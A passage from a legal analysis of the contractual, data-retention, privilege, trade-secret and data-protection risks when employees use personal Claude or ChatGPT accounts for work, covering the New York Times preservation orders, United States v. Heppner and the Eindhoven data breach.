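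Anthropic may have written the clause mainly to limit its liability, by making clear that someone who relies on a consumer product for business cannot claim business losses. The clause appears in the section on liability, in the same sentence that excludes lost profits, lost business, business interruption and lost business opportunities. It is not in the list of forbidden uses, which includes hacking and copyright infringement. But the clause is still worded as a promise by the user. If Anthropic considers a breach material, it may close the account without notice or refund, take legal action and hold the user responsible for Anthropic's resulting losses.

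In other respects a European consumer has the better contract:

| | General terms | EEA and Swiss terms |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial or business use | Barred only for trial access | Barred |
| User responsible for Claude's Actions | Yes | Yes |
| Direct damages | Excluded as far as the law allows | Not excluded as such, but the loss must be foreseeable |
| Cap | Six months' fees or $100 | Six months' fees or €100 |
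| Exceptions to the cap | Whatever the law requires | Fraud, death or injury through negligence, and rights that Anthropic cannot lawfully limit |
| General indemnity from the user | Yes | No |

The last exception to Anthropic's European cap could be important because it preserves the consumer's right to services that are of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described. If a private user asked Claude to sort her family photographs and it deleted them, she could argue that the service was unfit for its purpose and that the €100 limit does not apply. The account manager in Munich can try the same argument about client files, but Anthropic would reply that she had agreed not to use Claude for such work.

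The European terms may also not cover her. Anthropic limits them to consumers, whom it defines as people acting "wholly or mainly" outside their trade, business, craft or profession. Someone who subscribes to Claude Pro almost entirely for her job does not meet that definition. The commercial terms would not apply instead, because they exclude Claude Pro. A court might hold her to the European terms anyway, since she accepted them when she signed up, or it might apply ordinary contract law. Either way, she could lose consumer protections without gaining those of a business customer.

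### Other work that the terms forbid

Anthropic does not allow users, wherever they live, to rely on Claude or its Actions to buy or sell securities, or to give or receive advice about financial products. A financial adviser who uses a personal account to have Claude prepare recommendations for clients probably breaches the terms, even if the advice is sound.

OpenAI prohibits using output about a person for purposes that could have a legal or material impact on that person, such as decisions on employment, credit, housing, insurance and medical care. A manager who asks ChatGPT Plus to rank twelve job applicants and then invites the top three to interview has used output about people for an employment decision.

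A breach of this kind weakens any later claim by the user against the provider. If the ranking was discriminatory and a rejected applicant sued, the manager could hardly blame OpenAI for a use she had promised to avoid. Under Anthropic's general terms, a breach is also one of the grounds on which the user must indemnify the company.

### When the law overrides the terms

Both companies acknowledge that their exclusions may not hold everywhere, and they limit their liability only as far as the law permits. What the law permits depends on the country and largely on whether the user counts as a consumer.

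In the EU, a 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts protects consumers who accept standard terms they could not negotiate. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's disadvantage. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract normally stands. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including limits on liability for death or injury and clauses that inappropriately restrict a consumer's rights when a supplier performs badly.

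A blanket exclusion of direct damages, like the one in Anthropic's general terms, would be an obvious candidate for a court to find unfair, which may be why the European version does not contain it. The €100 cap is harder to judge. A court could find it out of proportion to the harm an agent with access to someone's whole mailbox can do. But the court could also accept that a company cannot insure every $20 subscriber against unlimited losses, particularly since Anthropic has already exempted the rights that the law does not allow it to restrict.

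EU law also lets consumers have a faulty digital service corrected, pay less for it or end the contract. These remedies do not restore a deleted folder, and EU law leaves compensation for such damage mostly to the member states.

These protections apply only if the user is a consumer, which the 1993 directive defines as an individual acting outside their trade, business or profession, so a company never qualifies. For contracts with a mixed purpose, the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2023 that a person is still a consumer if the professional purpose is not predominant. Someone who uses Claude Pro mostly for recipes and holiday plans, and occasionally for a work email, would therefore probably be protected. Someone who bought it to manage client accounts probably would not, which means that the people who expose the most company data through a personal agent are the least likely to be protected.

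National law may still help those who are not consumers. German courts, for example, also review standard terms in contracts between businesses, though less strictly than in consumer contracts.

In the United States, the outcome depends mainly on state law. California law governs OpenAI's general terms, and the state's civil code does not let anyone contract out of responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury or violations of the law. This rule protects businesses as well as consumers. But a typical agent accident, in which the software misinterprets an instruction and nobody intended harm, looks like ordinary negligence at most, and American courts often enforce caps on liability for negligence.

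A user could also argue that the cap is unconscionable, meaning too one-sided for a court to enforce. California's main consumer protection statute prohibits unconscionable terms, but it defines a consumer as someone who acquires goods or services for personal, family or household purposes. An employee who subscribed for work therefore faces much the same obstacle as in Europe. She can still argue unconscionability under general contract law, where a court would consider how little choice she had and how harsh the result is.

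## How long business data stays with the provider: the 2025 training change and the New York Times order

When a company discovers client data in an employee's personal AI account, it will usually want the data deleted. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to erase a chat from their systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. But deletion has no effect on a model already trained on the chat, and a court can order the provider to keep chats it would otherwise erase. The employer also cannot itself delete the chat.

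### Anthropic's training change

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train its models on chats and coding sessions from the Free, Pro and Max plans if users let it. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), existing users had until 8 October to choose in a pop-up window, and after that date they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. New users choose when they sign up. Under the consumer terms that took effect on 8 October, Anthropic may train on a user's inputs and outputs "unless you opt out" in the account settings.

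The change covers Claude Code on individual plans, so a developer who uses Claude Pro for work may be supplying her employer's source code for training. Anthropic excluded everything under its commercial terms, such as Claude for Work and the API.

The change affects only new or resumed chats. If an account manager discussed a price list with Claude in the spring of 2025 and resumed that chat in November, she brought it under the new rules. Her employer had no say in the choice, because the pop-up appeared in her account.

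Allowing training also extends the retention period. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may then keep the data in its training pipelines for up to five years in de-identified form, meaning without details that point to a particular person. Users who refuse stay on what Anthropic calls its 30-day retention period, but the 30 days begin only when the user deletes a chat. Chats they never delete stay in their accounts.

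### What an opt-out leaves open

Even after a user opts out, Anthropic may train on a conversation in two situations, one of which is when the user gives feedback. If the account manager clicks the thumbs-down button because Claude got a client's renewal date wrong, Anthropic stores the related conversation for five years and may train on it. She probably meant only to report the wrong date, but the conversation may include the whole client file.

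The other is a safety flag. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a violation of its usage policy, the company keeps the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven years. It may also train on flagged material to detect harmful content better, enforce its policies or advance its safety research. An account manager's renewal letters are unlikely to be flagged, but a security consultant who asks Claude about weaknesses in a client's network runs a greater risk, even if the work is legitimate.

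Claude also has incognito chats, which Anthropic does not use to improve its models even if the user has allowed training. But an employee has to remember to open one before she uploads anything.

### One customer file under both settings

Suppose the account manager uploads a spreadsheet to Claude Pro on 1 December 2026. It lists 300 clients with their contacts, prices and contract dates. She deletes the chat on 15 December.

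If she has opted out of training, the chat disappears from her history at once and from Anthropic's back-end storage by 14 January 2027. Anthropic may keep it longer if she gave feedback, a safety system flagged the chat, or the company has to retain it for legal reasons or a dispute.

If she has allowed training, the same 30 days apply to back-end storage, and Anthropic will not use the deleted chat to train future models. However, the data remain in any training run already in progress and in any model already trained on them. Anthropic does not spell out when it erases the de-identified copy in the training pipeline. If she had never deleted the chat, that copy could stay until December 2031.

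De-identification is designed to protect people and may not remove a company's secrets. Anthropic says it filters or obfuscates sensitive data, which should help with names and phone numbers. But a discount schedule without names can still be valuable to a competitor, and a contract's unusual terms may reveal the client to anyone who knows the industry.

Deleting a document cannot undo training on it, because a model does not store its training data as separate files. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, so that the model predicts the training text better. Each document slightly changes many of these numbers, and later documents change them again. If Anthropic deleted the spreadsheet from every server, the model would stay the same. The only certain way to remove the spreadsheet's influence is to retrain the model without it, which no provider is likely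 to do for one subscriber.

Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, but mostly ones that occurred many times, so a competitor who asks Claude for the client list is unlikely to get it from a spreadsheet uploaded once. However, the employer has no practical way to check whether Claude would reproduce it.

An uploaded spreadsheet is plainly an input, but Anthropic's consumer terms do not specify whether mail that Claude fetches from Gmail by itself is one too. If Claude summarises the mail in its answer, the summary is an output, which Anthropic may train on. Deleting the chat does not delete any files that Claude saved to the employee's laptop or the company's shared drive.

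### Retention by type of account

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets out the company's retention rules for organisations. OpenAI's chief operating officer summarised its retention rules for each plan in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), a statement about the newspaper's lawsuit.

| Account | Training by default | Who can delete chats or set retention | When the provider erases content | Rules as of |
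|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro, Max | Yes | The user | Within 30 days of deletion; up to 5 years for training data | July 2026 |
| Claude Team, Enterprise | No | The user; on Enterprise, also the employer | Within 30 days of deletion | June 2026 |
| Anthropic API | No | Mostly automatic | Within 30 days of receipt or generation | June 2026 |
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | Yes | The user | Within 30 days of deletion | October 2025 |
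| ChatGPT Team (now Business) | No | Each user | Within 30 days of deletion | October 2025 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu | No | The employer or school | Within 30 days of deletion | October 2025 |
| OpenAI API | No | The customer, for stored content | Logs after 30 days | October 2025 |

The 30-day retention period is nearly the same across plans, so they differ mainly in whether the provider trains on the data and who controls retention. Anthropic's longer retention periods for feedback and safety-flagged content also apply to business customers.

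Some organisations have negotiated zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and answers. This has not been available for Anthropic's most capable models since 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), the company keeps prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days on every platform, because it can detect some attacks only by comparing many requests. Customers with zero retention must switch retention on before they can use these models. Anthropic already kept individual subscribers' data, so nothing changed for them.

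### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. The Times and other news publishers also allege that people use ChatGPT to read their articles without paying. They wanted chat logs to prove it, but OpenAI was deleting some of them at users' request.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. The publishers asked again on 12 May, and the next day she ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025).

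The publishers argued that people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall are more likely to delete the chat, so the surviving logs would understate the problem. In its objection to the order (2025), OpenAI replied that the publishers had no evidence for this, and that the tens of billions of chats it already kept were enough for a representative sample. It said the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data was irrelevant to their claims. OpenAI also said that businesses trusted it with their "most confidential, trade secret, and privileged business information".

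District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright. A district judge changes a magistrate judge's order only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law, so Stein did not have to decide whether he would have issued the same order himself.

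In its objection, OpenAI called its data commitments to API customers "ironclad", although Wang had already suspended the 30-day limit for them. OpenAI had not broken its contracts, because it promises to delete data unless it is legally required to keep them. Anthropic makes a similar exception. Either company's users can therefore count on deletion within 30 days only if no court orders the company to keep the data first.

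### Which accounts the order covered

According to Lightcap, the order applied to ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and to API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. At a hearing on 27 May, the court confirmed that Enterprise was excluded.

What OpenAI kept depended on the customer's plan, regardless of how sensitive the content was. OpenAI kept chats that users had deleted from Free, Plus and Team accounts, but removed deleted Enterprise chats on schedule. A small company that paid for ChatGPT Team was therefore in the same position as an employee with ChatGPT Plus.

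The order might have only partly affected an uploaded customer file. OpenAI told the court that it had taken the steps immediately available to it, which preserved text prompts and outputs, but that description does not mention uploaded files. If an employee asked ChatGPT Plus to summarise a client spreadsheet and then deleted the chat, OpenAI may have erased the spreadsheet but kept the summary, including any names and prices in it.

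### What remained after the order ended

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after four and a half months. The publishers and OpenAI had agreed to end it, and Wang approved their agreement on 9 October in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025).

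The agreement did not release most of the chats that OpenAI had already set aside. It must continue to keep them, except those from requests made within the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Since the location of the request decides, an account manager from Munich who used ChatGPT Plus in a Chicago hotel that summer could still have a deleted chat in the archive. (The GDPR's own limits on storage are a separate matter.)

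OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts associated with 89 web domains that the publishers listed, wherever the users are. Most of the domains appear to be news sites, including the Indian newspaper *Deccan Herald*. OpenAI's ordinary deletion promise remained suspended for these accounts.

In an update of 22 October 2025, Lightcap wrote that OpenAI still held limited user data from April to September 2025. He said that only a small legal and security team could access it and that OpenAI was not giving it to the Times or the court at that time. The data probably goes back to April because OpenAI takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat, so some chats that users deleted in mid-April were still on its servers when Wang issued her order.

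If an employee in Chicago deleted a client conversation from ChatGPT Plus on 1 June 2025, she would have expected it to be gone by 1 July, but OpenAI still had it in October. If she had used an Enterprise account, the conversation would have been gone by July unless OpenAI had another legal reason to keep it.

### The order to hand over 20 million chats

The publishers also wanted to read chats that users had not deleted. They first asked for 1.4 billion of them, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. On 7 November, Wang issued a second order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), directing OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified consumer chats. She found that de-identification and the existing confidentiality order protected users well enough. She also noted that a California court had ordered Anthropic to give music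 publishers a sample of five million records, so the risk is not limited to OpenAI.

OpenAI had drawn the sample at random from chats between December 2022 and November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that the sample excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Business, as well as API customers. This time the exclusion also covered Business, the smaller business plan. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample also left out temporary and deleted chats, so employees who had deleted their chats in time did keep them out of it.

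Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026, finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats (quoted in MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). OpenAI then complied. It says it removed or masked personal and other private information, and that access controls prevent the Times from copying or printing chats irrelevant to the case. Anderson Kill considers it unclear how thorough the de-identification was. Employers face the same doubt as with training data, because a client's prices can remain sensitive after names are removed.

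In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs. They date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July, the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI for, among other things, allegedly deleting billions of chats or making them unsearchable, according to CADE Project's *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case* (2026). If the court agrees, other providers facing lawsuits may keep more data than they have to rather than risk keeping too little.

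A company whose data were in these chats had little chance to object. It probably would not have known about the chats, and OpenAI argued on behalf of its users, not their employers. When one outsider asked to join the case over the preservation order, Wang refused on procedural grounds.

### Why the employer cannot delete or export the data

The controls for deleting and exporting chats are in the employee's account, and without a contract the employer cannot give the provider instructions. The provider also has good reason to refuse an employer's request, because the employee is the customer whose privacy it has promised to protect, and her account may contain questions about her health or divorce alongside the client data.

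Under one exception in Anthropic's consumer terms, Anthropic may link an employee's account to her employer's enterprise account if she signed up with a work email address. An administrator may then be able to monitor and control the account, including its inputs and outputs. The exception doesn't help if the employer has no enterprise account with Anthropic or the employee signed up with a private address.

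Otherwise the employer depends on the employee, whose duty of confidentiality may oblige her to export the work-related chats and then delete them. If she refuses, the employer can ask a court to order her to, which takes time and costs money. By then the provider may have used the data to develop its product or shared them with third parties, as MoFo warned.

Asking her to delete everything immediately can be a mistake if a lawsuit is likely, because the chats may be evidence and American courts can penalise a company that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence. MoFo also points out that the company may have to disclose AI-generated material in litigation, or to a person who requests their own data, even if it never approved the tool. The chats may or may not be legally privileged. If she exports them before deleting them, the employer at least has a copy, though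 it has to trust her that the copy is complete.

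## Confidentiality and privilege in a personal account: United States v. Heppner

An agent with access to an employee's mailbox and drive may be able to read her company's legal advice and secret designs. The law protects this information only while it stays confidential. In February 2026, a federal court in Manhattan ruled that Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with fraud, could not stop prosecutors from reading his chats with Claude, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed Anthropic to disclose them. Unlike Heppner, an employee who uses a personal account for work gives away her employer's secrets rather than her own. That probably helps the employer, though no court appears to have decided such a case.

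### What Heppner did

Prosecutors accused Heppner of defrauding investors in GWG Holdings, a publicly traded company, of more than $150 million. After he received a subpoena and learned that he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports outlining what he might argue in his defence about the facts and the law. His lawyers had not told him to do this. He entered into Claude some of what they had told him, and later shared the reports with them.

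When FBI agents searched Heppner's home in November 2025, they seized about 31 documents that recorded these chats. His lawyers claimed the documents were legally protected, and the prosecutors agreed not to read them until the court decided. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled for the prosecutors on 10 February 2026 and gave his reasons a week later in *United States v. Heppner* (2026). He knew of no earlier American case on the question. He didn't specify which Claude plan Heppner had, but he cited the privacy policy for consumer accounts.

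### Attorney-client privilege

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep communications with a lawyer secret, even from a court. Rakoff applied a three-part test. The communication must be between a client and a lawyer, the client must have meant to keep it confidential and actually done so, and its purpose must be to obtain or give legal advice. He found that Heppner's chats failed at least two parts of the test, and perhaps all three.

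Rakoff considered the fact that Claude is not a lawyer enough to defeat the privilege claim. He also found that the chats were not confidential. He noted that under Anthropic's privacy policy of 19 February 2025, the company collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including regulators. It could do so in connection with a dispute even without a subpoena. Rakoff also cited Judge Stein's finding, in the decision on the 20 million ChatGPT logs, that users have no substantial privacy interest in such chats.

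That version of the policy predates Anthropic's decision to train on ordinary consumer chats, and Rakoff did not discuss Heppner's account settings. If an employee opts out of training today, one of Rakoff's reasons would apply less strongly to her chats, but Anthropic would still have the right to disclose them to third parties.

Rakoff found the purpose of the chats a closer question, because Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them. But Heppner had done so on his own initiative, so the issue was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself. Claude disclaims giving legal advice, and when the prosecutors tested it, it replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one.

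The reports did not become privileged when Heppner shared them with his lawyers. Rakoff added in a footnote that if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had waived the privilege, as he would have by telling any other third party. This part of the opinion should worry companies most, because by the same logic an employee who asks her personal Claude account to summarise a letter from the company's lawyer could end the privilege in that letter.

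### Work product

The work product doctrine is a separate protection for material prepared for a lawsuit. In the version Rakoff applied, it covers only what lawyers prepare or ask others to prepare, because its purpose is to keep lawyers' thinking private. Heppner's reports did not qualify because his lawyers conceded that he had acted on his own and that the reports did not reflect their legal strategy at the time.

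The work-product ruling did not depend on Heppner's use of Claude. If he had written the same reports by hand without his lawyers' involvement, they would not have been work product either. Attorney-client privilege, however, might have covered confidential notes he wrote for a meeting with his lawyers.

The ruling let prosecutors read the documents, but Rakoff suggested that using them in court could be problematic, according to Law360's *USA v. Heppner*. The court had scheduled the trial to begin on 6 April 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Heppner*. No appeals court appears to have reviewed the privilege ruling. A defendant normally cannot appeal such a ruling until after conviction and sentencing.

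### Business accounts and instructions from a lawyer

The opinion doesn't mention business accounts. An article in the National Law Review argues that the ruling depended on consumer privacy terms and the absence of a lawyer's direction, and that changing either fact would change the analysis. This is only partly right, because a business account has stricter confidentiality terms, but Claude isn't a lawyer on either a Pro or an Enterprise plan, and Rakoff considered that sufficient to reject the privilege claim.

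Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the reasoning in *Heppner* extends to some enterprise services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. If the account manager asks her company's chatbot whether a client can cancel a contract early, she may therefore create a record that the client can later demand in a lawsuit. The law firm Clark Hill points out in *Pause Before You Prompt* that business terms may also allow disclosure to regulators and other third parties.

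A business account should help more with a document that is already privileged, such as the lawyer's letter. The dispute would then be whether giving the letter to the provider counted as disclosing it. A provider that has promised the employer confidentiality and must follow its instructions is in much the same position as the employer's email host.

Rakoff also left open whether privilege could apply if a lawyer directed the use of Claude. He wrote that Claude "might arguably" then have functioned like a trained professional acting as the lawyer's agent. American courts have long extended privilege to some of these agents, including accountants who explain a client's finances to the lawyer. A lawyer's direction would also make it easier to claim work-product protection. But the privacy policy would still apply, so a lawyer who tells an employee to use a personal Claude account for this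 purpose would be taking an unnecessary risk.

### Courts that protected AI chats

On the day Rakoff announced his decision, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan ruled in favor of a ChatGPT user. Sohyon Warner, who had no lawyer, was suing Gilbarco for employment discrimination, and the company demanded all information about her use of AI in the lawsuit. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), Judge Anthony Patti refused the request because it came too late, and explained why it would have failed anyway. The federal rules for civil cases protect material that a party herself prepares for litigation. Patti called AI programs "tools, not persons" and wrote that Warner had not waived this protection by using ChatGPT, because only disclosure to an opponent, or in a way likely to reach one, would do that.

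Much of the apparent conflict arises because attorney-client privilege and work product protection treat disclosure differently. Attorney-client privilege depends on confidentiality, so telling an outsider can end it. Work product protection is meant to keep preparations from the other side, so disclosure matters only if the other side is likely to find out. Patti made this distinction himself, and his order therefore doesn't contradict Rakoff's finding that Heppner's chats lacked attorney-client privilege. However, Patti's view of ChatGPT as a tool is hard to reconcile with Rakoff's view of Claude and Anthropic as a third party.

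In March, a federal court in Colorado made a finer distinction in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), another employment case in which the plaintiff had no lawyer. Archie Morgan could claim work product protection for his AI use, so he could keep his strategy secret even though he had shared it with an AI service. However, he had to name any AI tool he had used with information that V2X had designated as confidential, according to eDiscovery Today's *Use of AI Does Not Eliminate All Expectations of Privacy, Says Court* (2026). The court also barred confidential material from consumer-grade AI platforms, as EDRM's *Important A.I. Work Product and Protective Order Decision* (2026) reports.

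Two state courts ruled on the issue in June. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) describes one of the cases, a dispute between Tate Group Automotive and Legacy Automotive Capital. After reading the disputed ChatGPT conversations in private, the judge found that a non-lawyer had not waived work product protection by sharing information with ChatGPT, and he expressly disagreed with *Heppner*. According to Haynes Boone's *Work Product Protection Can Extend to a Litigant's AI Conversations*, he relied on a Texas rule that covers material prepared "by or for a party".

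The next day, in *Assini v Hayward* (2026), a New York state court blocked a subpoena for a litigant's entire ChatGPT account. The court treated *Heppner* as a criminal case that did not control a civil one, according to Mondaq's *Subpoena for AI Prompts of Pro Se Civil Litigant Denied*.

| Decision | Court | Who used the AI tool | Work product protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner* | Federal, New York | Criminal defendant with lawyers, on his own initiative | No |
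| *Warner* | Federal, Michigan | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Yes |
| *Morgan* | Federal, Colorado | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Yes, but he had to name the tool |
| *Tate* | State, Texas | Non-lawyer on the plaintiff company's side | Yes |
| *Assini* | State, New York | Defendant without a lawyer | Yes |

*Tate* is the most useful of these for an employer, because a company won. But the courts disagree about whether a non-lawyer's preparations need a lawyer's involvement to count as work product. The difference between criminal and civil cases doesn't fully resolve the disagreement, because Rakoff rejected an earlier civil decision that had taken the broader view. A company sued in federal court in New York therefore can't assume the court will protect what its staff wrote with AI on their own initiative.

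### The comparison with cloud email

Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, the founder of a company that builds AI for courts, published a critique of *Heppner* in April 2026. They argue that Rakoff treated Claude as a person to whom Heppner had confided, when he should have treated it like a cloud word processor. In their view, telling an outsider ends privilege because the outsider might testify, have to hand over what they know, or decide to reveal it. Claude can't testify or decide to reveal anything. Microsoft and Google also reserve rights to process customers' content, and lawyers have used their services for years without losing privilege. The critics cite a 2017 American Bar Association ethics opinion, which accepts that a provider's technical ability to read data does not amount to disclosure.

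Rakoff had anticipated part of this argument, replying that using a cloud word processor does not make a document privileged and that every recognised privilege requires a trusting human relationship. These points answer the claim that a new chat with Claude should be privileged, but they don't explain why an already privileged letter should lose its privilege in Claude and keep it in Gmail. The cloud comparison is therefore most persuasive against the footnote on waiver.

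In *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026) defend the ruling. They concede that AI providers' terms on access and disclosure resemble those of cloud services, but argue that training, unlike storing email, adds the risk that a model might reproduce part of one user's text for another. They cite research from January 2026 that extracted long passages of copyrighted books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models. However, a letter uploaded once is much less likely to resurface than a widely copied book, and Langan and colleagues call the risk theoretical. They also think the appeals court for New York left Rakoff little choice on work product, because that court has used the narrower test for more than twenty years.

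Clio, which makes software for law firms, notes that people can reasonably expect privacy in Gmail, but considers testing arguments on an AI tool closer to talking to a lawyer than to writing in Google Docs. The comparison with such services also fits some uses of an agent better than others. Asking Claude to move a lawyer's letter to another folder is more like using a file manager, while asking it whether the lawyer is right is more like getting a second opinion.

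### Trade secrets

A trade secret is commercially valuable information that others don't know, such as a formula, a customer list or an unreleased design. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects it only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A company that can't show it took such measures may be unable to stop a competitor from using the information, even if the competitor stole it.

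IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) describes *Trinidad v. OpenAI* as the first decision to address AI uploads directly. Rebecca Trinidad, who had no lawyer, accused OpenAI of taking methods for developing AI that she had worked out in ChatGPT. According to EACCNY, a New York chamber of commerce, a federal court in California dismissed her trade secret claim on 5 January 2026 because she had not alleged any reasonable measures to keep the methods secret. The judge reasoned that by using ChatGPT she had disclosed them to "others under no obligation to protect" them (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics*).

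Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI* (2026) concludes from *Trinidad* and *Heppner* that courts so far have viewed confidential information as losing trade secret status when a company submits it to a consumer AI platform. The two cases only weakly support a general rule. *Heppner* was about privilege, and *Trinidad* was easy to decide because the owner had entered the secret herself and claimed no protective measures. Neither court had to consider an employee who uploads her employer's secret against its instructions.

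No decision appears to settle that question. Under the statute, protection depends on what the owner did, so one employee's lapse should not end it if her employer took sensible precautions. Suppose an engineer at a pump manufacturer connects her personal ChatGPT to a folder of unreleased designs. If the manufacturer had a clear rule against this, limited access to the folder and acted as soon as it found out, it could argue that she broke its safeguards. But if it reimbursed staff for ChatGPT Plus and let everyone open the folder, a competitor could argue that it had hardly any safeguards. Many employers would struggle to show sensible precautions, since only about a third of workers in Kolmogorov Law's survey knew of a clear written policy.

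The employer may also have a claim against the employee. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) describes the Connecticut case *West Technology Group v. Sundstrom*, in which a salesman had let an AI tool record and transcribe confidential meetings. He could still open the recordings after he lost his job, and his former employer sued him.

According to Ropes & Gray, a business account strengthens the employer's position if its terms prohibit training on the data, restrict human review and require the provider to keep the data confidential. A design that remains a trade secret when one employee enters it into an Enterprise account could therefore risk losing that protection if a colleague enters it into a Plus account.

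### Client documents in ChatGPT: a British tribunal's warning

Lawyers also have professional duties to keep their clients' information confidential. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), often called *Munir*, the UK's Upper Tribunal for immigration dealt with lawyers who had cited non-existent cases. One of them, Tahir Mohammed, told the judges that he had also pasted draft emails to clients into ChatGPT to improve them and uploaded the government's decision letters for summarising.

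The tribunal took a stricter view than Rakoff. In its opinion, uploading confidential documents to an "open-source" AI tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain, breaches client confidentiality and waives privilege. A lawyer who does this should tell their regulator and may face disciplinary action. The matter should also go to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection authority. The tribunal considered "closed" tools such as Microsoft Copilot free of these risks.

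This description is technically wrong, because ChatGPT is not open-source software and uploading a letter does not publish it on the internet. The distinction between open and closed tools also can't depend on the brand, because Microsoft offers Copilot to both consumers and organisations. The barrister Peter Fields argues in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed* that what actually happens to an uploaded document should change how lawyers read *Munir*.

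The law firm Osborne Clarke calls the passage the first direct comment by an English court or tribunal on AI tools and privilege, but notes that nobody had asked the tribunal to rule on that issue. Another court could therefore disagree. English law generally lets a client show a privileged document to an outsider in confidence without losing the privilege against everyone else, so a later court might look more closely at what the provider promised about confidentiality. For now, a British solicitor who lets a personal agent read client mail risks a disciplinary case whether or not the privilege survives.

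### When an agent reads the company's legal mail

Suppose Claude is searching the account manager's mailbox for expiring contracts and finds an email in which a lawyer explains why the company would probably lose a dispute with one of its clients. Claude reads the email, and Anthropic stores a copy with the chat. A year later the client sues, learns about the chat and demands the email, arguing that the company has waived its privilege.

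The company can make two arguments that Heppner could not. First, the privilege belongs to the company, and an account manager normally has no authority to waive it. The US Supreme Court held in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985) that this power rests with a company's management. Second, the account manager never chose to disclose that email, whereas Heppner deliberately typed his information into Claude.

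The client could reply that she chose to connect the whole mailbox, and that a company that knew of such connections and did nothing accepted the risk. This reply would be stronger if management had approved the use of personal accounts. If the chief executive connected her own mailbox to Claude Pro, the company could hardly argue that she lacked authority.

Besides protecting privilege, a company in a lawsuit often has to comply with a protective order, which limits what it may do with an opponent's confidential documents. If the order resembles the one in *Morgan*, an employee who lets a personal agent search those documents may put her employer in breach. Older orders may not mention AI at all. ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* reports that the judge in *Tate* left open how such orders apply and required an inventory, which few lawyers have budgeted for. If the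 relevant chats are in a former employee's personal account, the company may be unable to find out what it has to list.

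## Data protection law when staff use personal accounts: Eindhoven and Victoria

An employer usually remains responsible under data protection law when an employee puts other people's data into a personal AI account, even if doing so breaks a rule. Public bodies in the Netherlands and Australia have had to answer to regulators for this. Under the GDPR, the people affected can also claim compensation from the employer, which will seldom recover much of it from the AI provider or the employee.

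### Eindhoven

The Dutch city of Eindhoven reported a data breach on 23 October 2025, after a check of the previous 30 days found that staff had uploaded many files about residents and colleagues to public AI websites such as ChatGPT. Lintermans writes in *Privacy and LLMs* that a letter to the city council mentioned CVs, internal reports and records under the Youth Act, the Dutch law on care for children, and that the files came mainly from social services. His company sells AI training, but *AI in the Workplace* (Westhoeve, 2026), a note from the law firm Ploum, also describes the leak. Westhoeve attributes it to ignorance and convenience rather than malice.

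Eindhoven could not determine what staff had uploaded before the 30 days began, and it did not inform affected residents individually. A parent who has dealt with the city's youth services may therefore never learn whether OpenAI received their child's file.

Eindhoven blocked the public AI websites, tightened its monitoring and asked OpenAI to delete the files. Staff could still use Microsoft's Copilot through a business account within the city's own secured environment.

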